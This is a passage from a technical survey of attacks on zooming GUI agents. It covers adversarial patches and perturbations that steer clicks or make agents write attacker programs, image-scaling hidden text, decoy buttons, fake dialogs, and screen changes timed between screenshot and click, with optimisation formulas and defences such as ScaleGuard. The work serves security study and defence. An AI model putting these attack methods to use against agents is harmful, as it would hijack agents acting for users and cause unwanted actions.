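The exact version of this trick, in which two different images become identical when shrunk, is fragile. Of the 20 configurations tested with bicubic resizing, the 17 that allowed it all had whole-number ratios, and the three that ruled it out did not. The ratios for a 3840-pixel-wide screen on Claude are about 1.5 and 2.6, which aren't whole numbers. Ordinary pictures also left little room for hidden marks. Of 200 benchmark images, 48 yielded identical pairs, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight. But a GUI attack could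 still work if the shrunken images differed too little for the model to use the difference.

An agent also can't easily tell from the shrunken image when it needs another view. Cakiroglu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge steps in visual reasoning problems, and tried to predict from the shrunken image alone when it should look again. None of their predictors did significantly better than never looking again. Choosing the best of ten crops with knowledge of the right answer raised the model's average score by 3.5 percentage points, but always taking a higher-resolution crop lowered it by 2.1, so zooming in every time as a defence can make a model less accurate.

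A GUI agent is safest when its overview isn't shrunk at all, as with GPT-6 Astra's "original" setting, because the attack works only when the image is shrunk. When the overview is shrunk, the outcome depends on how much, whether the agent zooms in on the image before acting, whether that crop arrives at native resolution, and which view the loop uses when the two conflict.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues measured the effect of the first condition, and the tile experiment is relevant to the third. Nobody seems to have tested the other two on a page with an image that changes when shrunk. In the 300-picture test, the models described the large and small versions separately, so they never had to reconcile them. A small extension of that experiment could show a model the shrunken version and then the native crop in the same conversation. This would directly test whether the crop undoes the effect of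 the overview.

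## Do adversarial perturbations and patches survive cropping and enlargement?

An adversarial perturbation depends on exact pixel values and their arrangement. Cropping and enlarging change both, so they often undo a perturbation if the attacker didn't plan for them. An attacker who did can optimise one image to work across many views. Nobody seems to have tried this against a crop and refocus loop, but researchers have tested most parts of such an attack separately.

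### An old argument about image classifiers

Early attackers usually computed a perturbation for one exact image, and a slight blur or small crop could spoil it. In 2017, Brown and colleagues instead optimised an adversarial patch over many positions, sizes and rotations, so it kept working when it moved. Their best-known example was a printed sticker that made an image classifier report a toaster when the sticker was placed next to a banana.

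Other researchers tried to use the fragility of ordinary perturbations as a defence. In 2018, Guo and colleagues proposed cropping and rescaling images before classifying them, along with JPEG compression and other transformations. Xie and colleagues resized each image to a random size and added random padding, so the attacker couldn't know in advance which version the classifier would receive.

But the attacker could know the range of possible versions, and that turned out to be enough. Expectation over transformation, a method from Athalye and colleagues, optimises the perturbation for its average effect across the whole range:

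minimise E_T [ L( f( T(x + δ) ), y ) ]

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, δ is the change the attacker adds, T is a randomly chosen transformation such as a crop, f is the model, and y is the output the attacker wants. L measures how far the model's output is from y, and E_T averages over transformations. The second line limits the change in each pixel value to ε. At each step, the attacker's program draws some transformations, calculates which pixel changes would lower L in those views, and adjusts the image slightly. Changes that lower L in most views build up, while those that lower it in one view but raise it in others tend to cancel out.

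Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this method in 2018 to break several defences that relied on random transformations. Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) similarly conclude in *SteeringFrames* that simple transformations remove many perturbations, unless the attacker included those transformations when training the perturbation.

The method has two limits that matter for an agent that zooms. It prepares the image only for the kinds of transformation the attacker sampled, and it optimises an average, so an image can do well overall and still fail in a particular view. Such a failure is a minor problem against a classifier that processes a single view, but a bigger one if the attack has to work in three views in a row.

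### Attacks on grounding models

Two studies have attacked grounding models with perturbations spread over the whole screenshot. In April 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested three open models, allowing each colour value to change by at most 16 steps out of 255. To disrupt a click, they pushed the model's internal representation of the screenshot as far as possible from the original. To steer a click, they made the coordinates of a tiny area in the top-left corner more likely. They did this at full resolution and at about 200,000 pixels, the size that the oldest model, SeeClick, receives. These are the average attack success rates in percent:

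| Model | Disrupting, full resolution | Disrupting, low resolution | Steering, full resolution | Steering, low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | not tested | 72.73 | not tested | 76.33 |
| OS-Atlas | 59.00 | 63.37 | 0.43 | 3.66 |
| UGround | 41.32 | 70.90 | 9.85 | 23.30 |

The disruption figures are relative drops in accuracy, so under attack UGround still hit about 52% of its targets at full resolution, but only about 21% at low resolution.

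This could mean that a shrunken overview is easier to attack than a crop at native resolution. If so, zooming would help even before considering whether the same perturbation survives in both. However, current commercial models receive far more detail than that, and the study didn't test a loop, in which the model sees the same altered screenshot first in a coarse view and then in a fine one.

In August 2026, Ran and Zhao reported much stronger attacks with the same limit on pixel changes. For disruption, they weighted each possible digit by its probability to get an expected coordinate, then pushed the resulting click as far from the target as they could. This works poorly for steering, because the expected value can be right when the most likely digit is wrong. Suppose the attacker wants the digit 5, and the model gives a probability of 48% to 1, 16% to 8 and 36% to 9. The expected value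 is 5, but the model will write 1. So for steering, they raised the probability of the wanted digits directly.

The next table gives the attacks' success rates in percent, counting only targets that the model hit on the unaltered screenshot. The last row is for attacks computed on one model and tested on the other.

| Condition | OS-Atlas, disrupting | OS-Atlas, steering | UGround, disrupting | UGround, steering |
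|---|---|---|---|---|
| No processing | 75.07 | 44.86 | 72.93 | 62.67 |
| JPEG compression | 19.61 | 4.55 | 16.83 | 3.75 |
| Slight blur | 20.92 | 3.12 | 13.09 | 2.25 |
| Attack computed on the other model | 38.56 | 8.71 | 17.01 | 3.37 |

The attacks are strong on unprocessed images. Steering UGround to the most distant quarter of the alternative targets worked 52.0% of the time, so the attack was not limited to nearby targets. In a smaller test that limited pixel changes to 4 levels out of 255, disruption succeeded about 54% of the time on both models, and steering succeeded 24.91% of the time on OS-Atlas and 34.67% on UGround.

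JPEG compression and blurring removed most of the effect. Part of the remaining disruption is ordinary accuracy loss, because JPEG compression alone made OS-Atlas miss at least 6% of the targets it would otherwise have hit. The rate at which the attack steered the agent to the attacker's chosen button is more informative, since ordinary mistakes rarely land there. That rate fell below 5% in every case.

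Ran and Zhao didn't test cropping, enlarging or shrinking. But the blur in their test mixed each pixel with its immediate neighbours, and shrinking a screenshot usually does something similar. A perturbation computed for the pixels on the display would therefore probably lose much of its strength in a shrunken overview. The attack wasn't designed to withstand the blur or the compression, so these results don't show how well an attack that was would work.

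The last row shows a more serious obstacle for an attacker without the model's weights. Steering rarely transferred between the two models, although both are built on Qwen2-VL. Disruption transferred better. Ran and Zhao also repeated the method of Zhao and colleagues, which distorts the representation of the whole screenshot. When computed on UGround, that attack disrupted OS-Atlas 54.72% of the time, compared with 38.56% for Ran and Zhao's own attack. Perhaps a general distortion transfers more easily than a preference for particular digits.

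### Patches that take over an agent

Perturbing the whole screen requires more control than most attackers have. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger and colleagues used patches that covered about one-seventh of the screenshot, either in the middle of a desktop background or as the picture in a social media post. They tested the patches in a Windows environment on an agent that used Llama 3.2 Vision models, whose weights are public. They counted an attack as successful only if the model wrote out the attacker's whole program exactly.

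The patch had to survive the agent's processing of the screenshot. A screen parser, a program that finds buttons and text, drew numbered boxes on the screenshot, so Aichberger and colleagues placed the patch where no box would cover it. They accounted for resizing by including a close mathematical approximation of it in their calculations. They also rounded every change to a whole pixel value, because a display can't show fractional values.

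A patch optimised for one screenshot and one user request always worked on that pair. With other requests, it worked between 31% and 100% of the time, depending on the patch and the model's sampling temperature. But it never worked on a different screenshot, even when the desktop background was the same and only the icons around the patch had moved. The model processes the image as a whole, so changing the surroundings altered the effect of an identical patch.

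Optimising over 12 requests and 12 screenshots solved this. With 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots, the patches succeeded every time when the model always chose its most likely next word, and 75% to 90% of the time at the most random setting. The optimisation took up to 28,000 steps instead of at most 3,000. With an unfamiliar screen parser, the success rate fell to between 24% and 98%. When the agent encountered the patch partway through a task, on screenshots the attack hadn't used, the patches succeeded 38% to 67% of the time.

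One patch optimised for three Llama models had an average success rate of at least 90% across them. It failed on the fourth vision model in the same family, which it had not been optimised for. An attacker would therefore need to know which model an agent uses, or optimise the patch for several likely ones.

We can't tell from these patches whether zooming would help, because the patch apparently stayed in the same place and shrank by the same factor in each screenshot, even though the icons and other posts changed. A crop would change the patch's position, scale and surroundings at once. Aichberger and colleagues list random cropping as a possible defence that might also make the agent less accurate, but they didn't test it. The contrast between their two sets of patches suggests that a patch optimised only for the overview would often fail in a crop, and that an attacker could fix this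 by adding crops to the optimisation.

### When two pixels are enough

The most direct evidence on cropping comes from an attack by Bissenali and colleagues that altered only the decorative frame around a picture. The altered frame changed the model's internal state so that it became more willing to answer harmful requests. StrongREJECT scores how useful a reply is to someone with a harmful purpose, from 0 to 1. On the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the attack raised this score from 0.07 to 0.57.

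They had used expectation over transformation to make the frame withstand blur, noise and JPEG compression, but not movement. They then transformed the framed picture in four ways:

| Change to the framed picture | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Shrink to 75% and enlarge back | 0.48 |
| Shrink to 50% and enlarge back | 0.15 |
| Keep 98% of each side and enlarge back | 0.09 to 0.15 |
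| Shrink to 98% and paste onto a grey background at a random position | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Shift by up to 2 pixels | 0.09 to 0.15 |

The paper gives a single range for the last three. Shrinking the image to 75% and enlarging it back to its original size blurs it considerably but keeps everything in place, and the attack mostly survives. Shifting the image by up to two pixels doesn't blur it but almost completely removes the attack's effect.

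This happens because Qwen2.5-VL divides an image into tokens of 28 × 28 pixels, and the frame was exactly one token wide. While the attacker trained the frame, each token along the edge contained only frame pixels, always in the same arrangement. A small shift splits the pattern between neighbouring tokens, so the model receives combinations of pixels that the attacker never optimised.

The grey-background test is meant to imitate a picture inside a screenshot, so it is the closest to a GUI agent's situation. The corner of a picture on a web page can fall at any of 784 positions (28 × 28) relative to the grid. An attacker might get the position right for one known layout, but a crop starts a new grid at its own corner. In ZoomClick, that corner depends on the model's last answer. The first crop in the earlier numerical example began 1,459 pixels from the left of the screen. If the model had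 answered three pixels further to the right, the crop would have begun at 1,462, and every picture in it would have shifted three pixels relative to the grid.

A loop like this would probably defeat a frame that its maker hadn't trained against shifts, at least in the crops. Cropping also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures only slightly, from 70% to 68%. But the same paper shows how quickly an attacker can adapt to other changes. A very slight blur cut the frame's score from 0.39 to 0.16 when the frame hadn't been trained against blur. After that training, the defender needed a stronger blur, which lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 70% to 64%. Bissenali and colleagues suggest training against shifts as a next step but haven't done it.

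### Does optimising over crops help?

Several attackers already include crops in their optimisation, though for a different reason. In *Mosaic*, Lan, Shen and colleagues (2026) wanted images computed on open models to make closed models, whose weights they didn't have, comply with harmful requests. They optimised each image through a series of random crops, each covering about half to nine-tenths of the picture, so that it wouldn't depend too closely on one view. They also reworded the request and used the closed model's responses to improve their attempts.

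Optimising over crops raised the success rate by about six percentage points on each of three commercial models:

| Version of the attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.66% | 70.73% | 67.01% |
| Without crops | 63.41% | 64.28% | 60.63% |
| Without image optimisation | 44.76% | 42.88% | 40.35% |

The bottom row also shows that much of the success doesn't depend on the perturbation, since the altered request achieves over 40% without it.

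The results of *Mosaic* and *SteeringFrames* differ but don't contradict each other. Bissenali and colleagues trained without crops and found that a crop removed the effect. Lan and colleagues trained with crops but gave the commercial models the whole image, so the extra six points measure how well the attack carries over to new models. Neither study trained an image on crops and then tested it on crops, which is the combination that matters here.

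Lan and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o worked best with crops in the moderate size range above and was weaker with very small ones. ZoomClick's crops cover a quarter and about 9% of a 3840 × 2160 screen, well below that range. Smaller crops may be harder to cover with the same image, but Lan and colleagues measured only how well the attack worked on the full picture in their test.

### What an attacker gains from knowing the patch size

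If a shift of two pixels can ruin an attack, an attacker benefits from knowing where the grid lines fall. Hu and colleagues inferred this from the models' ordinary answers about coloured grids. They estimated that patches were 16 pixels wide for GPT-4o, which resized every image to 512 × 512, and 14 pixels wide for two Claude models. The Claude estimate is half the width of the block that Anthropic's documentation counts as one token. A small version of the experiment cost between about $10 and $50 in queries.

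They then used these findings to attack models whose weights they couldn't access. They took 1,000 photographs and tried to make each model name a particular wrong object. As a baseline, they computed the changes to the photographs on three open image models, using random crops and flips. In two further versions, they passed each image through one company's resizing steps during optimisation and tried to make the attack fail under the other company's.

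| Attack | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Aimed at GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Aimed at Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Knowing the resizing steps helped the attacker, but it didn't make a weak attack strong. The baseline already succeeded on most photographs with GPT-4o, and the attack aimed at Claude 3.7 still failed on more than four-fifths of them. Both models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

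Together with the weak transfer of the earlier attacks, these results suggest that it is easier to make a closed model mistake one object for another than to make it write an exact coordinate or a complete program. An attacker without access to a GUI agent's weights might therefore do better by making the wrong button resemble the right one to the model, so that the agent itself chooses the wrong button's coordinates. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works on small interface elements.

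To attack a loop, the attacker needs to know how it resizes both the overview and the crops. Much of this is already public for some commercial models, and ZoomClick's crop sizes come from a published formula. The position of the grid within a crop is harder to know, because it depends on where the model pointed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if a system chooses crops based on the image's content. This limitation applies when the cropping is part of the model's own processing. If the developer's program does the cropping separately, an attacker can still study the model on its own.

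### What the attack must do in each view

The consequences for a whole loop can only be inferred from its design, and they depend heavily on what the attacker wants.

To steer a click, the attack has to produce different answers in different views. Suppose an attacker wants ZoomClick to click at pixel (2600, 800) on a 3840 × 2160 screen. In the overview, the model has to answer (0.677, 0.370). The program then cuts out a region 1920 × 1080 pixels around that point, and the target is now in the middle of the view. If the perturbation makes the model repeat its first answer, the position becomes

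x = 1640 + 1920 × 0.677 ≈ 2940

y = 260 + 1080 × 0.370 ≈ 660

which is 340 pixels too far right and 140 too high. Repeating the same answer in the next crop moves the click to about (3110, 560). The attack works perfectly in the sense that the model writes the same digits every time, but the click ends up hundreds of pixels from the button.

An attacker can correct for this by changing the wanted output along with the view:

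minimise E_T [ L( f( T(x + δ) ), T(y) ) ]

T(y) is the position of the chosen button within the transformed view. For most crops this is close to the centre, because ZoomClick centres each crop on the last answer. The attacker therefore needs the model to give the button's position in the overview and then about (0.5, 0.5) in every later crop.

ZoomClick also helps the attacker by making its crops predictable. Once the attack has put the first answer where the attacker wants it, ZoomClick centres the next crop there. If that answer varies by up to 10 pixels in each direction, only 441 crops are possible, compared with about two million for a defence that cut a random 1920 × 1080 region from this screen. The 441 crops overlap almost completely, and expectation over transformation has worked across much wider ranges than these small shifts. The attacker still has to allow for different displays,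 browser settings and scroll positions, but those would also complicate an attack on an agent that looks at the screen only once.

Other loops are less predictable. UI-Zoomer sets the size of its crop from the scatter of its sampled answers, so an attack that changes those answers also changes the crop. Claude selects its own region and may not zoom at all. An attacker could run the same agent many times and record which regions it tends to choose on a given page, but would still have to prepare the image for a wider range of views.

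Zooming also changes how much of the view the attacker controls. A 300 × 250 pixel advertisement fills 0.9% of a 3840 × 2160 overview. If it lies entirely within ZoomClick's crops, it fills 3.6% of the first and about 10% of the second. ZoomClick sends the model only the crop, so an advertisement outside it cannot influence that answer. Zooming therefore removes altered pictures far from the chosen point and gives more influence to those close to it. A crop at native resolution also keeps the altered pixels exactly as displayed, without the blending that weakens them in a shrunken overview.

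Making an agent misclick is easier than making it click where the attacker chooses. The last crop determines the click, so an attack that works only there can still make the agent miss. An attack that works only in the overview has to push the first crop so far off target that the agent can't recover in later views.

The malicious patches, which take over the agent, face the same limits in a crop as hidden text does. ZoomClick would keep only the position, but a separate model that plans the agent's actions from the overview would still be exposed to the patch. With Claude, a patch that fails in the overview might still work in the crop.

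### Why success rates per view don't multiply

Multiplying the success rates for each view is probably not a reliable way to estimate the protection from zooming. If steering UGround works 62.67% of the time in each of three views, multiplication gives about a 24.6% chance that it works in all three. But that calculation assumes the outcomes are independent, which is unlikely when the model, the instruction and the altered pixels are all the same.

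Suppose an attacker tries to steer clicks on 10,000 screens. In any one view, the attack works 90% of the time on half of the screens and 10% of the time on the other half. For simplicity, assume that the results in different views are independent once we know which kind of screen it is.

| The attack works in | Easy screens | Hard screens | All screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overview | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
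| The overview and first crop | 4,050 | 50 | 4,100 |
| The overview and both crops | 3,645 | 5 | 3,650 |

The attack succeeds 50% of the time on average in each view. Multiplying these rates gives 12.5% for all three views, but the true figure is 36.5%, almost three times as high. The two extra views work very well on screens that are already hard to attack but hardly protect the easy ones.

Multiplication can also be wrong in the other direction. A patch optimised for a single view might work every time in the overview and never in a crop, just as the single-screenshot patches never worked once the icons had moved. If an attack works half the time in each of three views, it could work in all three on anywhere from 0% to 50% of screens. An attacker who optimises for the whole sequence of views will try to get close to 50%.

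Assuming that views are independent overstates the danger of an attack that needs to succeed in only one of them. For the same 10,000 screens, that assumption gives an 87.5% chance that the attack works in at least one of the three views. The true figure is 63.5%, because the additional successes mostly occur on easy screens where the attack had already worked in another view.

To know where the click would land, researchers would have to run the loop on the altered screenshot and let it choose its own crops. Even a careful measurement in each view can be misleading if they instead crop around the correct button and check whether the model still finds it. After a successful attack on the overview, the loop would crop somewhere else, and the correct button might not be in view.

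## Can an attacker steer where the agent zooms, or change the screen between looks?

In a crop and refocus loop, the agent's answer at each step determines what it sees next, and each extra look gives the screen more time to change. An attacker could exploit either. Researchers have changed the screen while desktop, browser and phone agents were deciding what to do, but their descriptions of these agents mention no zoom step. Nobody seems to have steered a zooming agent's crops, so the claim that an attacker could do so is inferred from how the loops work.

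### Recovering from a wrong first answer

A loop that only narrows its view can correct a mistake only if the target lies inside the next crop. Suppose the last answer was (x, y) and the next crop, centred on it, is w pixels wide and h pixels high. A target at (X, Y) stays in view if

|X − x| ≤ w / 2 and |Y − y| ≤ h / 2

For ZoomClick's first crop on a 3840 × 2160 screen, these limits are 960 pixels horizontally and 540 vertically. Suppose the correct button is at (2900, 600), but the model's first answer lands on a decoy at (1800, 600). The crop then spans x = 840 to x = 2760, which leaves the correct button 140 pixels outside it. If the loop stays within this crop, zooming in further cannot bring the button back into view.

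ZoomClick has a slightly better chance of recovering, because it cuts every crop from the original screenshot and the second crop can extend past the border of the first. The second crop is 960 pixels wide, so the correct button would reappear if the second answer fell within 340 pixels of the first crop's right-hand border. But the decoy is in the middle of the first crop, so the model is unlikely to answer near the border.

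The edges of the screen also help keep the target in view. A crop centred 300 pixels from the left edge would extend 660 pixels beyond the screen. ZoomClick normally shifts such a crop back inside, so it runs from 0 to 1920 and includes targets up to 1,620 pixels to the right of the answer. With this rule, every first crop contains the centre of the screen. A target in a corner is the easiest to lose, because it stays in view only if the first answer falls in the sixteenth of the screen nearest that corner.

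The agreement test raises the sideways limit only slightly, from 960 pixels to about 1,010 at most, because ZoomClick uses a quadrant's answer only if it is less than 50 pixels from the whole-screen answer. In the example, the model might find the correct button in the top-right quadrant, but the program would discard that answer because it is 1,100 pixels from the decoy.

A loop that can zoom out again doesn't have this limit. In GUI-Lens, the model chooses the position and size of each crop, and a separate call to the same model checks whether the crop contains the target. If the check fails, the search restarts from the full screen. On 300 ScreenSpot-Pro tasks, Fu and colleagues found that removing the check lowered accuracy by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 5.0 for MiniMax-M3. GPT-5.5 lost 1.7 points, which was not significant. These tests didn't include attacks, though, and a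 decoy that fools a model once may fool it again when the same model checks the crop.

A zoom loop may get stuck on the wrong region even without an attacker. On OSWorld-G, a benchmark of ordinary desktop screenshots, ZoomClick did worse than a single look with all three models Fu and colleagues tested. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, dropped from 68.0% to 43.5%. They attribute this to the loop committing to the first region it chooses. That can't be the whole explanation, because ZoomClick raised the same model from 18.3% to 38.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where targets are smaller and there is more to gain from enlarging them.

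Keeping the target in view isn't always enough either. Fu and colleagues checked how often a quarter-screen crop around a model's first click contained the target. The rate was the same for Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V4.1, but DeepSeek-V4.1, which reasons at length, gained twice as much from cropping.

An attacker could use computed pixels to cause a large first error, since Ran and Zhao steered clicks even to distant elements. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related case where a model's internal zoom-in and highlighting steps failed to recover the relevant evidence from a perturbed image. But that model zoomed within its internal representations, so the case is weak evidence about agents that receive a new crop.

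### Decoys and false dialogs

A decoy can be much simpler than a perturbation. A page owner could draw a button that resembles the right one in the overview and place it far enough away that the first crop excludes the original. If the decoy also looks right in the crop, the agent clicks it, as the attacker intended. Even if the crop reveals that the decoy is fake, the right button is no longer in view.

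A decoy close to the target is less useful to an attacker because the first crop shows both buttons in more detail, which gives the model a chance to notice the difference. Zooming should therefore protect best against crude decoys near the target and worst against good copies far from it. An advertiser can usually make a good copy but can't choose its distance from the target, because the site decides where the advertisement goes. These are all inferences, since nobody appears to have tested them on a zooming agent.

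A fake dialog can be more convincing in a crop that leaves out its surroundings. A web page can draw something that looks like an operating system security warning, but it normally can't draw over the browser's address bar. In the overview, the warning's position inside a web page is a clue that it is fake. If the address bar ends 120 pixels from the top of a 3840 × 2160 screen, ZoomClick's first crop leaves it out whenever the answer is more than 660 pixels down, a region covering about 70% of the screen. The crop then shows the warning sharply, with no sign of the browser around it.

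*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that classified a small crop around each planned click as safe or dangerous. In 20 scenarios, identical grey buttons with labels such as "Send" and "Confirm" had either a harmless or a harmful effect. The filter caught none of the harmful ones. This was almost inevitable, because the buttons looked the same by design and the filter was a small classifier rather than an agent. A ZoomClick crop is also larger and may contain useful surroundings.

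An earlier screen can also affect how an agent reads a dialog. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian et al., 2026) tested this on six Android agents with a genuine request to confirm file deletion. Before the request appeared, an attacker-controlled app showed either an unrelated screen or a message about clearing a full cache. The agents confirmed the deletion in 1 of 60 trials after the unrelated screen and in 34 of 60 after the cache message. After the cache message, confirmations ranged from 3 of 10 trials for two of the agents to 10 of 10 for AutoGLM.

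An overview could prepare a zooming agent to accept a false dialog in the same way. Claude keeps its earlier images in the conversation, so a misleading explanation elsewhere on the page would still be there when it examined the crop. ZoomClick starts each call without memory and would see the explanation again only if the crop included it, so its narrow view might protect the user here.

Agents don't always click on an attacker's dialog, even when it blocks the task. In 45 trials in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never clicked on a warning in the middle of the desktop. In most of them, it reported that it couldn't proceed and did nothing, so the attacker stopped the task but didn't gain control of the agent.

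### Triggering a zoom or preventing one

ZoomClick zooms on every instruction, so an attacker has no trigger to manipulate. RegionFocus zooms only after an execution error. A fake button that opens the attacker's page without an error would therefore prevent a second look, while a control that fails when clicked could cause one.

UI-Zoomer uses disagreement among eight sampled boxes, together with the model's confidence. The formula that Tang and colleagues give makes it possible to work out what a decoy would do. Suppose four samples choose the right button and four choose the decoy, with identical boxes on each button. Of the 28 pairs of boxes, 12 overlap completely and 16 don't overlap at all, so the average overlap is 12 / 28, or about 0.43. If the average confidence is 0.8, the total is

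0.43 + 0.8 = 1.23

With UI-Venus-7B's threshold of 1.0, UI-Zoomer would therefore choose one of the buttons without zooming, even though the samples were evenly split. An attacker can prevent the second look without getting every sample to pick the same button.

Once confidence is low enough to start a zoom, a more even split between the decoy and the correct button makes the crop more likely to include both. UI-Zoomer ignores the two outermost boxes when it sizes the crop. If five boxes land on the decoy and three on the correct button, one of those three remains and widens the crop enough to include both. If six land on the decoy and two on the correct button, UI-Zoomer discards both correct boxes. The crop then shrinks to 512 pixels around the decoy and excludes the correct button if it is more than about 256 pixels away.

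Since Claude usually zooms in on things that are too small to read, an attacker could prompt a zoom with small print or avoid one by giving a false button a large, clear label. Both are inferences from Anthropic's description of the zoom action, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often they would work.

### Extra looks and endless loops

Extra zooming makes the agent slower and more expensive to run, even if the final click is right. Nobody seems to have published such an attack and measured how much extra zooming a page can cause. An attacker would gain little from trying this on ZoomClick, which makes at most seven calls per click whatever the page shows. A loop that restarts after a failed check is more exposed.

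GUI-Lens limits most models to eight rounds of cropping and six retries. With GPT-5.5, it finished within four rounds on 95.1% of the 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro tasks and used all eight on only about four tasks (0.25%). Ordinary screens therefore rarely reach the limit, but a page full of near-copies that repeatedly failed the check could push many more searches towards the limit, which would still stop them.

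Anthropic's sample program for computer use stops after ten responses from Claude. According to the documentation, a limit is meant to prevent endless loops and unexpected costs. One response can request several actions, including several zooms, so the limit doesn't cap the number of images. A developer worried about cost would need to count both responses and images.

There is better evidence of agents getting stuck when a page changes. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on one-time passwords and human checks that expire, and all ten failed. When an agent responds too late, the page gives it a new challenge, and this can repeat for as long as the agent is slower than the time limit. The study didn't measure how many retries this caused or what they cost. Zooming before answering uses up more of the time limit, so it could make an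 agent miss a deadline it would otherwise have met and enter this loop.

Qian and colleagues exploited agents' attempts to recover from a redirected click. When an action landed in the wrong app, the agents often tried to return to the original app and continue. That app, which the attacker controlled, could then show another harmless-looking button and redirect the next click too. Three of the five agents tested for this returned every time, and the other two did so 45.7% of the time. Repeating the attack let the attacker carry out tasks that needed several clicks, such as sharing a photo.

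### Changes between the overview, the crop and the click

In computer security, a "time of check to time of use" flaw is one where a program checks something and then acts on it after it has changed. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes an agent that plans from a static view of a page and clicks after the page may have changed. The agent can then click the wrong thing even if it read the screen perfectly.

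The delay between the screenshot and the action is long enough to exploit. Xu measured an average of 6.51 seconds on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. For the phone agents Qian and colleagues tested, average delays ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues assumed the most realistic attacker for a web agent, one who controls only the page. In one test, a subscription pop-up covered an article link after the agent had chosen where to click. In another, the user had asked the agent to buy a ticket for no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. Seven of the ten agents failed when the layout changed. The other three resisted because they selected an element in the page's code rather than a position on the screen. All ten failed when the price or other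 information changed but the button stayed where it was.

A zooming agent that clicks by position would face the same problem as the seven. Cropping might help it find the button more accurately, but the click would still land on whatever was at that position when it arrived.

Xu's attacker had far more control and could already run programs on the user's desktop. One second after each screenshot, the attacker changed what would receive the click. These are the percentages of trials in which the click went to the attacker:

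| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| A hidden window appears over the button | 100 | 57.8 | 0 |
| A transparent layer covers the page | 100 | 91.1 | 100 |

The figures in the middle row are low because the attacker had positioned the window for Claude's usual click, and the other two models tended to click lower. An attacker who knew this could move the window. Zooming could make such an attack more reliable, because accurate clicks are easier to predict. Xu didn't test a loop, so this is an inference from the misses.

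### Old crops and fresh crops

ZoomClick and UI-Zoomer reuse a saved screenshot, so extra looks delay the click without revealing any changes to the screen. If each model call takes three seconds, making three calls in a row instead of one increases the delay from three seconds to nine. Qian and colleagues make a similar point about agents that pause to reason for safety, since the pause gives an attacker more time.

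Claude's zoom takes a fresh picture, and Xu's results suggest which changes to the screen it could reveal. Just before each click, a program compared the 160 × 160 pixel patch around the planned position with the same patch in the old screenshot. The patch changed noticeably every time a hidden window had appeared over the button. It didn't change for a banner in the corner of the screen, outside the patch, or for the transparent layer, which had no visible pixels. A fresh crop would have the same limits, and Claude would also have to notice any change it showed.

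A fresh crop can also create a new kind of error if the agent combines it with outdated information from the overview. Suppose an advertisement loads after the overview is captured and pushes a button down by 90 pixels. Claude zooms in, reads the button's label correctly and decides to click it. If it takes the button's position from the overview instead of working it out from the crop, it will click 90 pixels too high.

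Claude can request several actions in one response, and the developer's program carries them out before Claude sees the results. If a response contains a zoom followed by a click, the crop can't influence the click, even though a log would show that the agent zoomed in first.

An attacker would have trouble placing a change exactly between two looks, because taking a screenshot doesn't normally notify the page, though Qian and colleagues found that delays were stable enough to measure in advance on a similar phone. An agent that zooms a varying number of times is harder to predict, and a change made too early may appear in a fresh crop. But an attacker only needs to change the screen between the last look and the action, and every agent in these studies had a delay there.

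## Which defences suit an agent that looks more than once?

An agent that zooms already has several views of the same screen, and comparing them can expose some deceptions. But views of a legitimate screen differ too, so a developer has to know which differences are suspicious.

### Text that appears only in the small view

Shrinking an ordinary picture can make text illegible, but it shouldn't make new text appear. Zhao, Ji and colleagues used this to build ScaleGuard, a detector for their own attack, which hides commands in a picture's textures. ScaleGuard reads each picture once at 512 × 512 pixels, then nine more times after shrinking it to 256, 128 and 64 pixels a side with each of three resizing methods. It rejects the picture if text missing from the large version appears consistently in the small ones.

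One threshold sets how many small views must contain the text, and another sets how similar the transcripts must be. The researchers chose both thresholds using 30 attack pictures and 30 matching clean ones, then kept them fixed. On 70 new attack pictures, the defence cut successful attacks from 43 (61.4%) to 17 (24.3%). Median filtering, JPEG compression, blurring and random masking helped no more than area averaging.

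Another test gave the attacker access to the finished detector. The attacker retrained the picture generator once, on eight pictures that had slipped past ScaleGuard. Of 40 new pictures, 17 worked without the defence (42.5%) and 6 worked with it (15.0%). ScaleGuard rejected 27.5% of the attack pictures, down from 40.0% before the retraining, but fewer of the new pictures would have worked even without the defence. One round on eight pictures is a mild test, and a determined attacker could run many more.

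The size of the benefit is uncertain for another reason. When a stricter judging model counted only exact matches to the hidden message, ScaleGuard cut the attack's success rate from 15.7% to 5.7% in the first test and from 17.5% to 7.5% in the second. The second drop, from seven pictures to three, could be due to chance.

ScaleGuard raised no false alarms on 70 clean pictures in the first test or 40 in the second. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%, or two false alarms in a task with fifty screenshots. Real interfaces may also be harder than these pictures because they are full of labels. If a model misreads a blurred label the same way in several small views, ScaleGuard could mistake the error for hidden text.

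The defence also needs ten readings per picture, and the paper doesn't report how long they take. A crop and refocus loop could probably do this with less computation, because it already has a shrunken overview and a crop at native resolution. The program could have the model transcribe the same region in both images and look for text that appears only in the overview. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

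### Why the reverse test fails

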